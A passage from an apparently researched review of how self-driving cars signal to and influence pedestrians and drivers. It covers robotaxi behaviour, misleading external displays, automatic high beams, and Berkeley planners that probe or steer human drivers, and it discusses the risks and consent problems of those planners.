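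But some people use what they learn in ways that make the cars stop more. Ten participants described taking advantage of driverless cars, for example by cutting in front of them. One had fun stepping off the kerb at the last second, which was enough to make a car stop. A cyclist rode more and more slowly in front of a Cruise car to see what would happen, and the car slowed too, until it stopped completely.

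Nineteen others said they were more cautious around the cars, and 17 let them pass before moving. Waiting for the car to pass can also cause a standoff if the car is waiting for the pedestrian.

The earlier research that Nordhoff and colleagues review is similarly divided. In some experiments, pedestrians accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars, while other people waited until the car had stopped. Much of this work used simulators or an ordinary car made to look automated. The interviews are more realistic, but people were interviewed only once and had to recall how they had changed. Filming the same residents' crossings over several months would be a better test.

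People are probably adapting, then, though not all in the same way. Familiarity also has limited use at a four-way stop, because a driver who knows that a self-driving car tends to hesitate still doesn't know whether it will wait two seconds or five. What she has learned may also stop being true when the company updates the software.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

By late 2025, Waymo's cars in San Francisco had become noticeably less deferential. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow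 line to get past, as a human driver would.

Specialists broadly support that kind of flexibility. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, and showed them a video of an automated car catching up with a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines and an empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first but were willing to bend a traffic rule when following it strictly would undermine something more important. The study examined what a car should do, but not how the cyclist or an oncoming driver would interpret it.

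The change seems to have reduced some of the hesitation that Brown filmed. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown because they weren't agile enough, and once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now finds they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off with the car beside it instead of waiting for its own turn. In the illustration of two cars that keep starting together, a car that reliably went first would end most standoffs, because the other driver would see it moving and wait.

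Pedestrians may experience the change differently. When Marc Schreiber walked across a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, the car started accelerating as soon as he had passed its front end. The software had probably calculated correctly that he was clear of the car's path, but Schreiber was used to how Waymos had behaved before and was taken off guard. He preferred the cars when they strictly followed traffic laws, and guessed that Waymo had made them more aggressive.

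Cars that drive assertively can also leave out useful signals. The Waymo at the four-way stop changed lanes without indicating seconds after it set off. When Nordhoff and colleagues asked how driverless cars communicate, 33 of the 52 participants mentioned turn signals, headlights or hazard lights. Nordhoff's team submitted the study in April 2024, so the interviews describe the older, more cautious driving style. Residents interviewed today might report fewer blocked junctions and more surprises like Schreiber's.

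Bindley gives no counts of either, and her examples come from one company in the San Francisco area. Waymo's overall crash figures include years of cautious driving, so researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of the new style. In February 2026 Brown was still describing long waits and false starts at four-way stops, although Stockholm University doesn't say when he filmed them or whose cars they were. Waymo's cars probably hesitate less than they did in 2023. To find out whether people also understand them better, researchers would need to repeat the video study with footage from the same junctions before and after a software update.

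## Headlight flashes and external displays that people misread

People can misread a headlight flash or a lit symbol, even though it seems clearer than a car hesitating or creeping forward. The software may have switched the light on for an unrelated reason, or the signal may have been meant for someone else.

### How automatic high beams produce a flash

Many cars switch between high and low beams automatically. The software searches images from a camera behind the windscreen for oncoming headlights, tail lights ahead and street lighting. When it finds any of these, it dips the headlights, and once the road has been dark for a moment, it switches the high beams back on. *Testing and Validation of the Vehicle Front Camera Verification Method* calls this function high beam assist and explains that good light matters because night driving accounts for 40% of serious accidents, despite much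 less traffic.

Headlights that go from dim to bright and back to dim can confuse an oncoming driver, because a human driver produces the same sequence by pulling the headlight stalk. A single dip from bright to dim will look like ordinary courtesy. Software can produce the confusing sequence when it loses track of another vehicle's lights and then finds them again. For example, a crest may hide an oncoming car for two seconds, or heavy rain may blur a motorcycle's single headlight. Mistaking a reflective road sign for headlights can have a similar effect, because the software dips the beams and then brightens them again after the sign.

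Automatic high beams can produce accidental flashes as short as deliberate ones. If the software takes 0.3 seconds to recognise an oncoming car and dip the headlights, a driver coming over a crest sees 0.3 seconds of high beam. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* describes an experiment that used flashing headlights to signal to pedestrians, in which the lights also went on and off in 0.3 seconds.

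Someone the software was not responding to may also see the flash. Suppose a car with automatic high beams is travelling at 80 km/h on a dark road, and a driver is waiting to pull out of a side road ahead. The high beams come on after an oncoming car passes, then dip a second later when another car rounds the bend. The waiting driver sees a flash and may take it as an offer to let her out, although the Highway Code warns against assuming this. The car isn't slowing down, and if it is 100 m away, it will reach her in 4.5 seconds. The camera may not have detected her car, because its headlights point across the road.

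Drivers in other positions would read the same flash differently. Someone ahead who sees it in the mirror may think the driver behind wants to get past, and move over. An oncoming driver may check whether her own high beams are on. These responses usually do little harm, so "go" is the most dangerous reading, and it is also a natural one. In an earlier study cited by *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, people compared ten signals for the message "I am giving way", and flashing headlights ranked highest, averaging 4.18 on a 5-point scale.

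That rating came from a virtual-reality test with deliberate flashes. The way high beams work makes accidental misreadings plausible but doesn't show how common they are. Complaints would probably undercount them, because a driver who pulls out after a flash can't tell that software produced it.

Engineers could make accidental flashes rarer by having the software wait longer before it returns to high beam. With a three-second wait instead of one, the second oncoming car in the example would have appeared before the beams came on. However, the driver would have two more seconds of poorly lit road each time.

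### Cars that honk or flash on purpose

Some self-driving cars are designed to warn others with horns and lights. Waymo's cars honk at reversing vehicles, and Cruise's cars switched on their hazard lights when they got stuck. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026), in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 620 publications on external displays and similar signals, along with patents, concept cars and vehicles in use. They report that the Chinese company WeRide used a conventional horn in keeping with local traffic culture. Drive.ai, a former US start-up, worked on more socially appropriate honks that would vary with the situation.

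Unlike WeRide, two other Chinese companies, Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai, rely mainly on their cars' movements to communicate, according to Tran and colleagues. Zoox, in the United States, also signals sparingly, using coloured lights and ordinary indicators.

The review doesn't describe what triggers WeRide's horn, which matters more than how the horn sounds. In a city where drivers honk constantly, one more honk is unlikely to startle anyone, but people may also ignore a real warning.

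General Motors has patented a system for responding to people who deliberately interfere with a car, as some pedestrians and cyclists interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues did. Depending on the risk, the car could start with lights and sounds, then drive around the person or notify the authorities. A patent is not evidence that any car does this. If one did, its software would have to distinguish someone teasing the car from someone who is slow or confused, and if it made a mistake, the car would honk at a person who had done nothing wrong.

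### Waymo's roof display and the people who see it

Waymo introduced a dome of LEDs on the roofs of its cars in 2020. At first the dome displayed identifiers that helped passengers find the right car. By 2023 it also showed yellow and green icons to warn that a pedestrian was crossing or that someone was getting in or out, and it could alert cyclists that a door was about to open. Waymo has also added sounds, including a melodic high-pitched tone that helps passengers with poor vision find their car.

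A roof light can be visible to people other than the person it concerns. This is harmless for a passenger's identifier, since everyone else can ignore it. A pedestrian icon can be useful to several people at once. For example, a driver waiting behind a Waymo may not be able to see why it has stopped, but she can learn the reason from the icon.

An icon meant for one pedestrian could mislead another. Suppose a car slows down for a man at a crossing and displays a symbol to show that it is giving way. The symbol is correct for him, but a woman standing 15 m closer to the car also sees it and steps into the road. The car will not stop until it reaches the crossing, so she is now in its path.

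Patents from Lyft and Uber describe displays that adapt to where the viewer is. A display visible only from a certain angle would help show different messages to people who are far apart. But two pedestrians standing 2 m apart are separated by less than 4 degrees when seen from a car 30 m away, so it would be hard to show them different messages.

Wording can reduce the problem. Tran and colleagues found broad agreement in earlier reviews that a car should display what it is doing, such as "stopping", and not tell people what to do. "Walk" is an instruction to everyone who reads it, including someone with another car coming towards her in the next lane, while "stopping" only describes the car displaying it. "Stopping" would still have misled the woman before the crossing, because it doesn't show where the car will stop.

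### A light that came on when the car did not stop

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what pedestrians do when a car's external light signal is wrong. The 60 participants were aged 18 to 35 and were mostly students or employees of the University of Leeds. They could walk freely and see their own bodies in a room with a street projected around them. A car came round a blind corner at 30 mph (48 km/h), and each person decided whether to cross a single lane in front of it. A pulsing band of white light around the car meant that it was giving way, as the consent form explained.

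Each person went through 50 trials. In the first 36 the light came on 18 times, and each time the car stopped or slowed to let the person cross. In the 37th trial the light came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept going at the same speed. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in 2.8 seconds.

In that trial, 35% of the participants were on the road when the car passed. Most had walked up to the kerb and stopped, and some set off as soon as the light came on. Some noticed in time and stepped back, but others were more than a metre into the lane when the simulated car hit them.

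The light very probably caused these participants to walk out. Each participant had already met 12 cars that had no light on and did not stop, and almost nobody had stepped in front of those. The researchers had also excluded seven people who were careless with or without a light and repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not stopping, which left 53 in the analysis.

For half of the participants, the light normally came on one second before the car began to brake, and for the others one second after. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to make people more trusting and so more likely to walk out when it was wrong, but the timing made no significant difference at the first failure. When the light was wrong again in the last trial, nobody in the early group was on the road, while some people in the late group were. The researchers suggest that the early group had learned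 to wait and check whether the car was slowing, and that the late group had had less time to learn this.

The 35% rate can't be applied directly to real streets, because participants had seen 18 correct signals in less than an hour, nothing could hurt them, and the simulator had no engine sound. The simulated car also did not brake for people in its path, whereas a real self-driving car normally would. But even a much lower rate would matter in a large fleet. If a fleet encountered a million waiting pedestrians a day and its displays were wrong in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, there would be 10 false signals a day. At the rate in the experiment, three or four people would step in front of a moving car each day.

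Such an error can happen even when the light works properly. A car's planning software might switch on the display to give way to someone at the kerb, then cancel the plan when he walks off. Another pedestrian who has started to cross because of the display would then be relying on a plan the software has already cancelled. Kaleefathullah and colleagues note that a light meant for someone else could also have the effect they observed. They recommend teaching people that a display may not be addressed to them, although this seems unlikely to reach every pedestrian in a city.

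### Why nobody walked out in a smaller experiment

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reports what looks like the opposite result. In the study, 18 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each met an automated car 12 times. The car displayed either a green walking person, meaning it would stop, or a yellow hand, meaning it would not. A rubbish container blocked the pavement, and a banknote lay in the middle of the road as an extra reason to step out.

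For nine participants, the display was wrong in the ninth trial, and none of them crossed. In the other 207 trials, everyone crossed when the display showed a green person and waited when it showed a yellow hand.

The team alternated between two kinds of error, so only four or five of the nine people saw the dangerous one, a green person displayed on a car that kept going. The others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped, and they kept waiting after it had stopped. If each person who saw the green symbol had a 35% chance of walking out, as in Leeds, the chance that none would do so is 18% for four people and 12% for five. The two results are therefore compatible, and the Leeds figure deserves more weight because it is based on 53 people.

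Trust in the display dropped sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. None of the 18 participants told the experimenter that the display had made a mistake, and only 2 said afterwards that the car had not behaved as expected. Holländer and colleagues think this could lead to overtrust, in which people underestimate how likely a system is to fail or how bad the consequences would be. One error in 12 is too many for a traffic signal. Someone who crossed in front of four such cars a day would see a wrong display about every three days.

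People may follow a warning less readily than the participants who waited for the yellow hand. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* asked people to imagine a dangerous crossing where displays advised them not to go. Their average willingness to cross was between 3.35 and 3.49 out of 6 for the three designs. The study concludes that people would on average cross despite the warning, but scores this close to the middle of the scale look more like indecision.

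People can also read a message into a display that stays dark. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* points out that researchers have paid very little attention to this. In the ordinary trials of the Leeds experiment, one in three of the cars without a light gave way, so a car with no light showing might or might not stop. A pedestrian who has learned that robotaxis light up when they give way could wait needlessly when one with a broken display has stopped for them.

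### One light band for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Most research on external displays is about pedestrians. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether one display could work for other road users too. In virtual reality, 40 people aged 21 to 30 walked as pedestrians, drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and cycled on a fixed bicycle. In half of the scenes, the self-driving car had a cyan light band that pulsed when it was giving way. Some scenes included bystanders or other people who crossed the participant's path.

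The driver's scene was a standoff at a German junction without signs. The participant wanted to turn left but had to yield to a car on the right. That car had to yield to the self-driving car opposite, which had to yield to the participant. German traffic law doesn't settle who goes first, so one of the three has to give way voluntarily.

Participants trusted the car more when it had the light band, with an average rating of 3.72 out of 5, compared with 2.97 without it. They also felt safer and found the scenes less mentally demanding. Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can serve all three groups.

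Participants' behaviour supports this less well than their statements do. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the light, which is the desired effect in a standoff. The light made no significant difference to when pedestrians stepped into the road. Cyclists entered the junction 1.4 seconds later with the light. They had right of way over the turning car and did not need a signal from it, so the light may simply have held their attention. In two of the three kinds of scene, cyclists looked more at self-driving cars with the light band than at those without it.

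The study also can't show whether people would understand the light without an explanation. According to its description of the method, participants were not told what the light meant, to test whether it was intuitive. But the introductory text in the appendix explained that the strip would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross. The light was always accurate, so the higher trust was justified in these scenes. The Leeds participants also trusted their car more when it lit up.

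Some participants complained that the signal came too late, because it appeared only after the car had stopped. Colley and colleagues recommend switching it on three to five seconds before the car would reach the person, which at 30 mph is 40 to 67 m away. The Leeds results give some support to an early light, which got people moving sooner and did not make them more likely to walk out at the first failure. But an earlier signal also leaves more time for the car's plan to change before it gives way.

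### Displays or movement alone

Critics of external displays argue that they are unnecessary because people already judge what a car will do from its movement. A pedestrian can also check that judgement by continuing to watch the car. Displays distract her and can contradict the car's movement. If every company designs its own, she has to learn several sets of signals.

Supporters reply that movement can be ambiguous, particularly when a car is slowing down. Displays can also replace some of the information people got from a driver's face and show things that movement can't, such as whether the car is driving itself. People generally like the displays. Tran and colleagues think the dispute should be about when displays are needed, for whom and in what form. They compare it with the early arguments over audible signals at pedestrian crossings, which divided even organisations of blind people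 in the United States.

Experimental support for external displays is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results. Tran and colleagues counted 563 papers that were mainly about external displays. Only 14 dealt with malfunctions, misleading signals and similar problems, and only 10 with real deployments or tests on the road. A display that helps in studies where it is always right may still be a bad idea if it is sometimes wrong in traffic.

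Displays are easiest to justify when a car's movement gives no information, such as when a door is about to open or the car has already stopped. A light that meant "staying here" would have helped the family that a driverless car kept waiting for 11 seconds, provided the software could not release the brakes while the light was on. A failure would also be less dangerous than with an approaching car, because a stationary car that pulls away at 1.5 m/s² moves 0.75 m in the first second, while a car at 30 mph covers 13 m.

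Regulators have mostly concentrated on a simpler signal, a lamp that shows a car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lamps, China has drafted a national standard, and Singapore requires distinctive lighting on automated vehicles. Existing law restricts more elaborate displays. US rules limit the colours, positions and flashing patterns of a car's exterior lamps, and a United Nations regulation allows cars to project only white symbols onto the road.

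A lamp that shows only that the car is driving itself doesn't signal that the car will stop, so it can't be wrong about that, as the light in Leeds was. It could still affect how careful people are. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite a 2020 study of such a display by Faas and colleagues, in which some pedestrians worried that others would trust the car too much and pay less attention around it.

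## Research planners that influenced drivers without being told to signal

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describe a simulated self-driving car that met a human driver at a junction and backed up slightly so that she would go first. They explain that the planner's calculations produced this movement without "hand-coded signaling strategies" or any explicit model of communication.

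Waymo's engineers programmed their cars to honk but did not foresee how often they would do it. The Berkeley team specified that the human driver should go first and left the planner to find a movement that would make this happen.

### How the planner arrived at reversing

The Berkeley team thought that treating other drivers as moving obstacles made cars defensive and hard to read. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues on the same work compares two planners in a lane change. The obstacle-avoiding planner merges behind the human driver, while the other merges in front of her because it predicts that she will brake in response.

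Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral dissertation, sets out the method in full. It starts by learning what human drivers want. People drove in a simulator, and an algorithm worked backwards from their driving to a reward function, which is a formula that scores how good a stretch of driving is for the driver. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The reward is a weighted sum:

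*r*ₕ = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Each *f* measures one feature of the situation, such as speed, distance from the centre of the lane or closeness to another car, and each *w* sets how much that feature matters to the driver. The algorithm assumes that people usually but not always choose well, so an action becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls. It then searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. For example, if people brake early whenever another car comes close, closeness gets a large negative weight.

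With this reward function, the software can predict how the human would respond to any plan the car might follow:

*u*ₕ∗(*x*₀, *u*ᵣ) = argmax over *u*ₕ of *R*ₕ(*x*₀, *u*ᵣ, *u*ₕ)

The current state, *x*₀, contains the position, speed and heading of both cars. The robot car's plan, *u*ᵣ, is a list of steering and acceleration commands for the next few moments, and *u*ₕ is the same kind of list for the human. *R*ₕ is the human's total reward over that period. "Argmax" means the choice with the highest value, so *u*ₕ∗ is what the human would do if she maximized her reward perfectly.

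Finally, the planner picks the plan that turns out best for the car once the human has responded:

*u*ᵣ∗ = argmax over *u*ᵣ of *R*ᵣ(*x*₀, *u*ᵣ, *u*ₕ∗(*x*₀, *u*ᵣ))

*R*ᵣ is the car's own reward over the same period, and *u*ᵣ∗ is the plan that maximizes it. This reward depends on the human's predicted response, so the car can choose a plan because of what it is expected to get her to do. The car carries out only the first step of the plan, then observes the new situation and calculates again.

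There are far too many possible plans to try them all, so the software starts with one and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises the car's reward. To do this, it needs to know how a small change in the car's plan would alter the human's response. At her best response, she gains nothing from a tiny change in her own actions, which means that the derivative of *R*ₕ with respect to *u*ₕ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives the answer:

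∂*u*ₕ∗/∂*u*ᵣ = −[∂²*R*ₕ/∂*u*ₕ²]⁻¹ [∂²*R*ₕ/∂*u*ₕ∂*u*ᵣ]

This makes the calculation almost fast enough for real driving. But this kind of search finds a plan that is better than similar plans, not necessarily the best one overall, so a slightly different starting position can lead to a different manoeuvre. That makes it harder for engineers to list in advance everything the car might do.

These invented numbers show how the planner could choose to reverse. Suppose the car considers three plans at the junction. It gets 1 point for edging forward and loses 1 point for backing up, and the engineers have added a 5-point bonus if the human crosses first.

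| The car's plan | Human's reward for waiting | Human's reward for going | Predicted response | The car's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 4 | 3 | Waits | 0 |
| Edge forward | 4 | 1 | Waits | 1 |
| Back up slightly | 4 | 6 | Goes | −1 + 5 = 4 |

Backing up scores higher because it leaves the human more room, which makes crossing more attractive to her. Without the 5 points, edging forward would score higher. The Berkeley planner also had a term that rewarded the human action the team wanted, so it signalled without being told to only in the sense that the team didn't specify how it should influence the human.

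The model is built on the assumption that the human driver already knows the car's plan, because it covers such a short period that she can guess the rest. She therefore needs no signals. When the car reverses, she goes because it will be further away, and the calculation does not treat the reversing as a message. A real driver who sees a car roll backwards has to work out why and will probably read it as "after you", so the reversing becomes an implicit signal only when a person interprets it.

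### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and her colleagues tested the planner on 10 people with at least two years' driving experience. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car in a simple 2D simulator. In each of three scenarios, the researchers compared a self-driving car that had ordinary goals, such as going fast and avoiding collisions, with one that had an extra reward for changing what the human did.

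In one highway scenario, the team gave the car an extra reward that increased as the human drove more slowly. The car merged in front of people, who drove significantly slower than when it had only its ordinary goals. In another, the team rewarded the car for moving the human to the left or right. The car blocked two lanes, and people steered towards the third. At the junction, significantly more people crossed first when the team rewarded the planner for letting them. People's driving changed in the direction the planner predicted, although Sadigh notes that real drivers did not match the model perfectly.

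The first two results are not very surprising, since most drivers will slow down or steer around a car in their way. The junction result is more interesting because a car backing up doesn't force anyone to do anything. However, the study recorded where people drove but did not record what they thought the car was doing.

Such a planner can influence people even if its engineers don't make that a goal. Sadigh also simulated a car whose only task was to reach its destination as quickly as possible. The team's first paper presents merging in front of a human both as a way to slow her down and as a way for the car to reach its goal faster. A company could leave other people's behaviour out of the reward and still get a car that cuts in because it predicts that the driver behind will brake.

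### Braking to find out who is paying attention

The first planner used the same reward weights for every driver, although some people would not brake for a car that cuts in, and others might be looking at a phone. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) therefore gave the planner a way to infer each driver's type. They modelled a distracted driver by taking a reward learned from human driving and reducing the weight on avoiding collisions.

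The planner keeps a belief *b*(*θ*), the probability it assigns to each possible state *θ* of the driver, here attentive or distracted. After each human action, it updates the belief:

new *b*(*θ*) ∝ old *b*(*θ*) × *P*(*u*ₕ | *x*, *u*ᵣ, *θ*)

The last term is the probability that a driver in state *θ* would do what this one just did, given the situation *x* and the car's own action *u*ᵣ. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

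Suppose the planner has no idea whether the driver behind is attentive, so it starts at 0.5. The car brakes lightly. As an illustration, say that an attentive driver would brake early with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.3. If she does brake early, the probability that she is attentive becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

If she doesn't, it drops to 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. Either reaction tells the planner something, and it can calculate how much before the car touches the brakes. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

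*H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*θ*) log₂ *b*(*θ*)

At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. It is 0.81 bits at 0.75 and 0.54 bits at 0.125. The overall chance of early braking is 60%, so the expected remaining entropy is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54, or about 0.70 bits. The expected information gain from braking is therefore about 0.30 bits.

If the car holds its speed, attentive and distracted drivers behave much more alike. If they ease off in the same period with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, watching for that would provide only 0.014 bits of information, about a twentieth as much as when the car brakes. A planner rewarded for gaining information will therefore tend to brake, although nothing on the road requires it.

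Sadigh and colleagues added the information gain to the car's other goals:

*r* = *H*(*b*ₜ) − *H*(*b*ₜ₊₁) + *λ* × *G*

*G* is the car's ordinary reward, which includes avoiding collisions, and *b*ₜ and *b*ₜ₊₁ are the beliefs before and after the human acts. *λ* weights the ordinary goals relative to learning about the driver. The team chose its value by experiment. If it is too low, the car probes people when it should keep its distance.

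The car tested whether a human driver was paying attention by nudging into her lane or braking in front of her on a highway, and by inching forward at a junction. The researchers had specified only the reward for information, and the planner worked out the movements itself. An attentive driver slowed down or made room, while a distracted one tended to carry on. At the junction, the car stopped if the driver seemed distracted, and backed up to make space for her.

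Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part in the user study, again in a 2D simulator. They either concentrated on the road or played a mobile phone game as they drove. On average, the planner put the probability that a driver was attentive at 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages appear to combine results from the probing car and a passive car that only watched. Probing gave more accurate estimates for both kinds of driver, so the averages for the probing car alone were probably somewhat better.

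The difference between probing and watching was statistically clear, but the study had only eight participants, all young adults, and much of the statistical strength probably comes from measuring the same drives many times. The study also had only two kinds of driver, and participants knew which one they were supposed to be, but a driver on a real road may glance at her phone for two seconds and then look up.

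Braking in front of a distracted driver shortens the gap for the person least able to react. The planner braked less for distracted drivers, but it could detect distraction only from their reactions after it had started probing them.

Probing can also help the other driver. In another simulation in Sadigh's dissertation, a human was driving alongside the car and might have wanted to merge into its lane. The car slowed down and shifted away from her to see what she would do. This let her merge sooner if she wanted to, and it would look like courtesy to her, although the planner had no reward for helping her.

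In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car first probes a human driver to find out how fast she wants to go. Watching alone doesn't work well, because a driver stuck behind the car can only go as fast as it does, and the planner would estimate that as her preferred speed. If her preferred speed turns out to be above a set limit, such as 23 m/s (83 km/h), the car heads for the widest gap in the next lane and slows down to block her, so that she changes lanes there.

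That driver would see a car ahead brake on an open road, much as the drivers behind the Teslas did. She couldn't tell that the planner braked to make her move over. Many people would brake and stay in their lane, or report a fault.

### What the planners assume about other drivers

All of these planners depend on a model of the human, and the Berkeley team named several ways that model could fail. It needs a separate reward function for each type of driver, which may be hard to obtain and may be inaccurate. It also assumes that a driver's state stays the same throughout an encounter, but people change, and the car's probing could itself change them. Sadigh and colleagues give the example of a defensive driver who becomes more aggressive when the car tests her.

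They also did not test whether people would accept being probed, and they acknowledged that reactions might not always be positive. This is a serious gap for a car that would probe drivers on public roads, because those drivers have not agreed to take part and may resent a car that brakes to see what they do, particularly if they find out it was deliberate. A study could measure acceptance by asking participants after each drive what they thought the car had been doing and how they felt about it.

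The first planner also assumes that the human only reacts to the car and never tries to influence it. The residents Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed did try to influence cars, for instance by stepping off the kerb at the last second to make one stop. Someone who learns that a car backs up at junctions could creep forward each time to make it back up, and the planner would give way again because it treats each encounter as new.

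Both papers also deal with one human at a time. At a real junction, another driver may be waiting behind the car that backs up, and she would see it reversing towards her. In San Francisco, a Waymo in her position would have honked. Adding more people is difficult because they react to each other as well as to the car, and Sadigh writes that it isn't obvious how to set up the problem.

Her dissertation also reports less welcome behaviour from the probing planner. In some cases its ordinary reward, which balanced safety against reaching a goal, was not enough to stop the simulated car from coming dangerously close to the human's car or even hitting it. In other runs the simulated car left the road, or swung from side to side in its lane because of small asymmetries in the simulated surroundings. Like the reversing, the swinging was an unrequested result of the same kind of optimisation. A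 driver who saw it might think the car was about to change lanes or that its driver was drunk.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a later journal article, reports that probing drivers also made the car more efficient, because it could act on what it had learned. This answers one objection to the second paper, that learning about a driver isn't useful in itself. It also gives companies a commercial reason to want such a planner, which makes it more important to know how the people being probed feel about it.

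### A cost for inconveniencing other drivers

Anca Dragan, who co-wrote both 2016 papers, also co-wrote a reply to them, *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers observed that cars using the newer planners cut people off or inched forward at junctions to go first. They considered this acceptable sometimes but did not want cars to do it all the time.

Their planner minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, and the cost has a second part for courtesy:

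*C*ᵣ = *C*(self) + *λ* × max{0, *C*ₕ − *C*ₕ(alt)}

*C*(self) covers the car's own objectives, such as safety, speed and comfort. *C*ₕ is the human's cost under the car's plan, and *C*ₕ(alt) is her cost in some alternative situation. *λ* sets how much the human's inconvenience counts. The "max" means that the car is penalised for making her worse off than in the alternative but not rewarded for making her better off. Sun and colleagues based this on research showing that people mind losses more than they value gains.

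Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human driver has a cost of 10 if nobody disturbs her. A car can merge tightly in front of her, with a cost of 4 for itself and 16 for her, or leave a larger gap, with a cost of 7 for itself and 12 for her. With *λ* at 0, the car counts only its own cost and merges tightly, because 4 is less than 7. With *λ* at 1, it also counts the full increase in her cost, so it leaves the larger gap, which totals 7 + 2 = 9 against 4 + 6 = 10 for the tight merge. The two totals are equal at *λ* = 0.75, and above that value the car leaves the larger gap.

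The simulations showed the same pattern. In a lane change, a car with no courtesy cost merged close in front of the human driver and made her brake. As the team raised *λ*, the gap grew until she could keep her speed. In a left turn across an oncoming human driver's path, the car with no courtesy cost went immediately and forced her to brake, while the courteous car waited in the junction until she had passed.

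A small difference in starting speed could change the manoeuvre. On a simulated road a tenth of full size, when both cars started at 0.85 m/s (about 31 km/h at full size), the courteous car merged in front of the human with a large gap. At 0.9 m/s, it slowed down and merged behind her. Both choices are considerate, but a driver used to one might not expect the other.

The planner also needs a definition of the alternative situation, and Sun and colleagues tried three: the human has the road to herself, the car does all it can to help her, or the car carries on as before. The choice made no difference in the simple lane change. But when a human wanted to turn right as the car came from her left, the car went first under the third definition and slowed down to let her go under the other two. Whether the car yields therefore depends on what its engineers think the human is entitled to. If she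 expected to wait, a car that slows down for her may leave her wondering why, as Färber described with oncoming drivers.

In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane, so it had to use the oncoming lane to get past. A human driver was coming the other way, and another vehicle was following the car. With a high enough *λ*, the car backed up to block the vehicle behind it until the human driver had gone by. Sun and colleagues had given the planner no courtesy cost for the vehicle behind, and they thought this behaviour might not be practical on real roads.

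The penalty that the researchers added to restrain one unplanned behaviour produced another, which also involved reversing. They acknowledged that being courteous to everyone is difficult when many people are around. They also found *λ* hard to set, and suggested that it could be higher when a car has no passengers. This fits Ehrhardt's finding that passengers were less happy when their car slowed down a lot for someone else.

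To test whether human drivers are courteous in this sense, the team used recordings of 153 lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They fitted a cost function to 100 of them, with and without the courtesy term, and used each version to predict the other 53. The version with courtesy matched the drivers' behaviour more closely and left larger gaps for the car behind. This is reasonable evidence that drivers take account of the person they merge in front of, but they may do so to avoid being hit rather than out of kindness. The version without courtesy may not have fully captured that self-interest, because it included only the distance to other cars, not how fast they were approaching.

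The courtesy cost would probably not have stopped the car from reversing at the junction in 2016, because reversing lets the human go first and leaves her better off by her own reward function. It also doesn't account for confusion, since the modelled human always understands the car's plan and responds perfectly. To do that, a planner would need to model a person who can misunderstand the car. The "humans" in the driving simulations were also cost functions, so the study can't show whether people would find the courteous car considerate or notice the difference.

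### Planners trained by trial and error or on human driving

In principle, newer methods could produce the same kind of influence without the equations. With reinforcement learning, a planner improves by trial and error, repeating actions that earned a high reward. If simulated drivers usually yield when the car edges forward, and the car gets through the junction sooner, the planner will learn to edge forward. Engineers would find no rule about influencing people. Whether edging forward works on a real street depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones, and tests that use simulated drivers have the same weakness.

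Planners that learn from recordings of human driving could instead acquire such behaviour by imitation. People nudge into lanes and creep forward at junctions, and others respond, so the planner is likely to nudge and creep as well. It could also learn courtesy, if Sun and colleagues are right that human drivers show some. But people who creep forward usually watch for a reaction, and a planner that has learned only the movement might continue when a person would have stopped.

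There seems to be no published evidence that the planners of 2025 and 2026 have learned to influence people in these ways. The closest example is from the Carnegie Mellon University Argo AI Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research, where Christoph Killing and colleagues trained cars to negotiate a narrow street with oncoming traffic. Tech Briefs reports that their algorithm used reinforcement learning with several cars at once and modelled how likely each driver was to pull over for another. The cars learned to drive defensively and to interpret what others were doing, which is different from learning to change what others do. The researchers had tested the algorithm only in simulation. The project is also several years old, since Argo AI closed in 2022.

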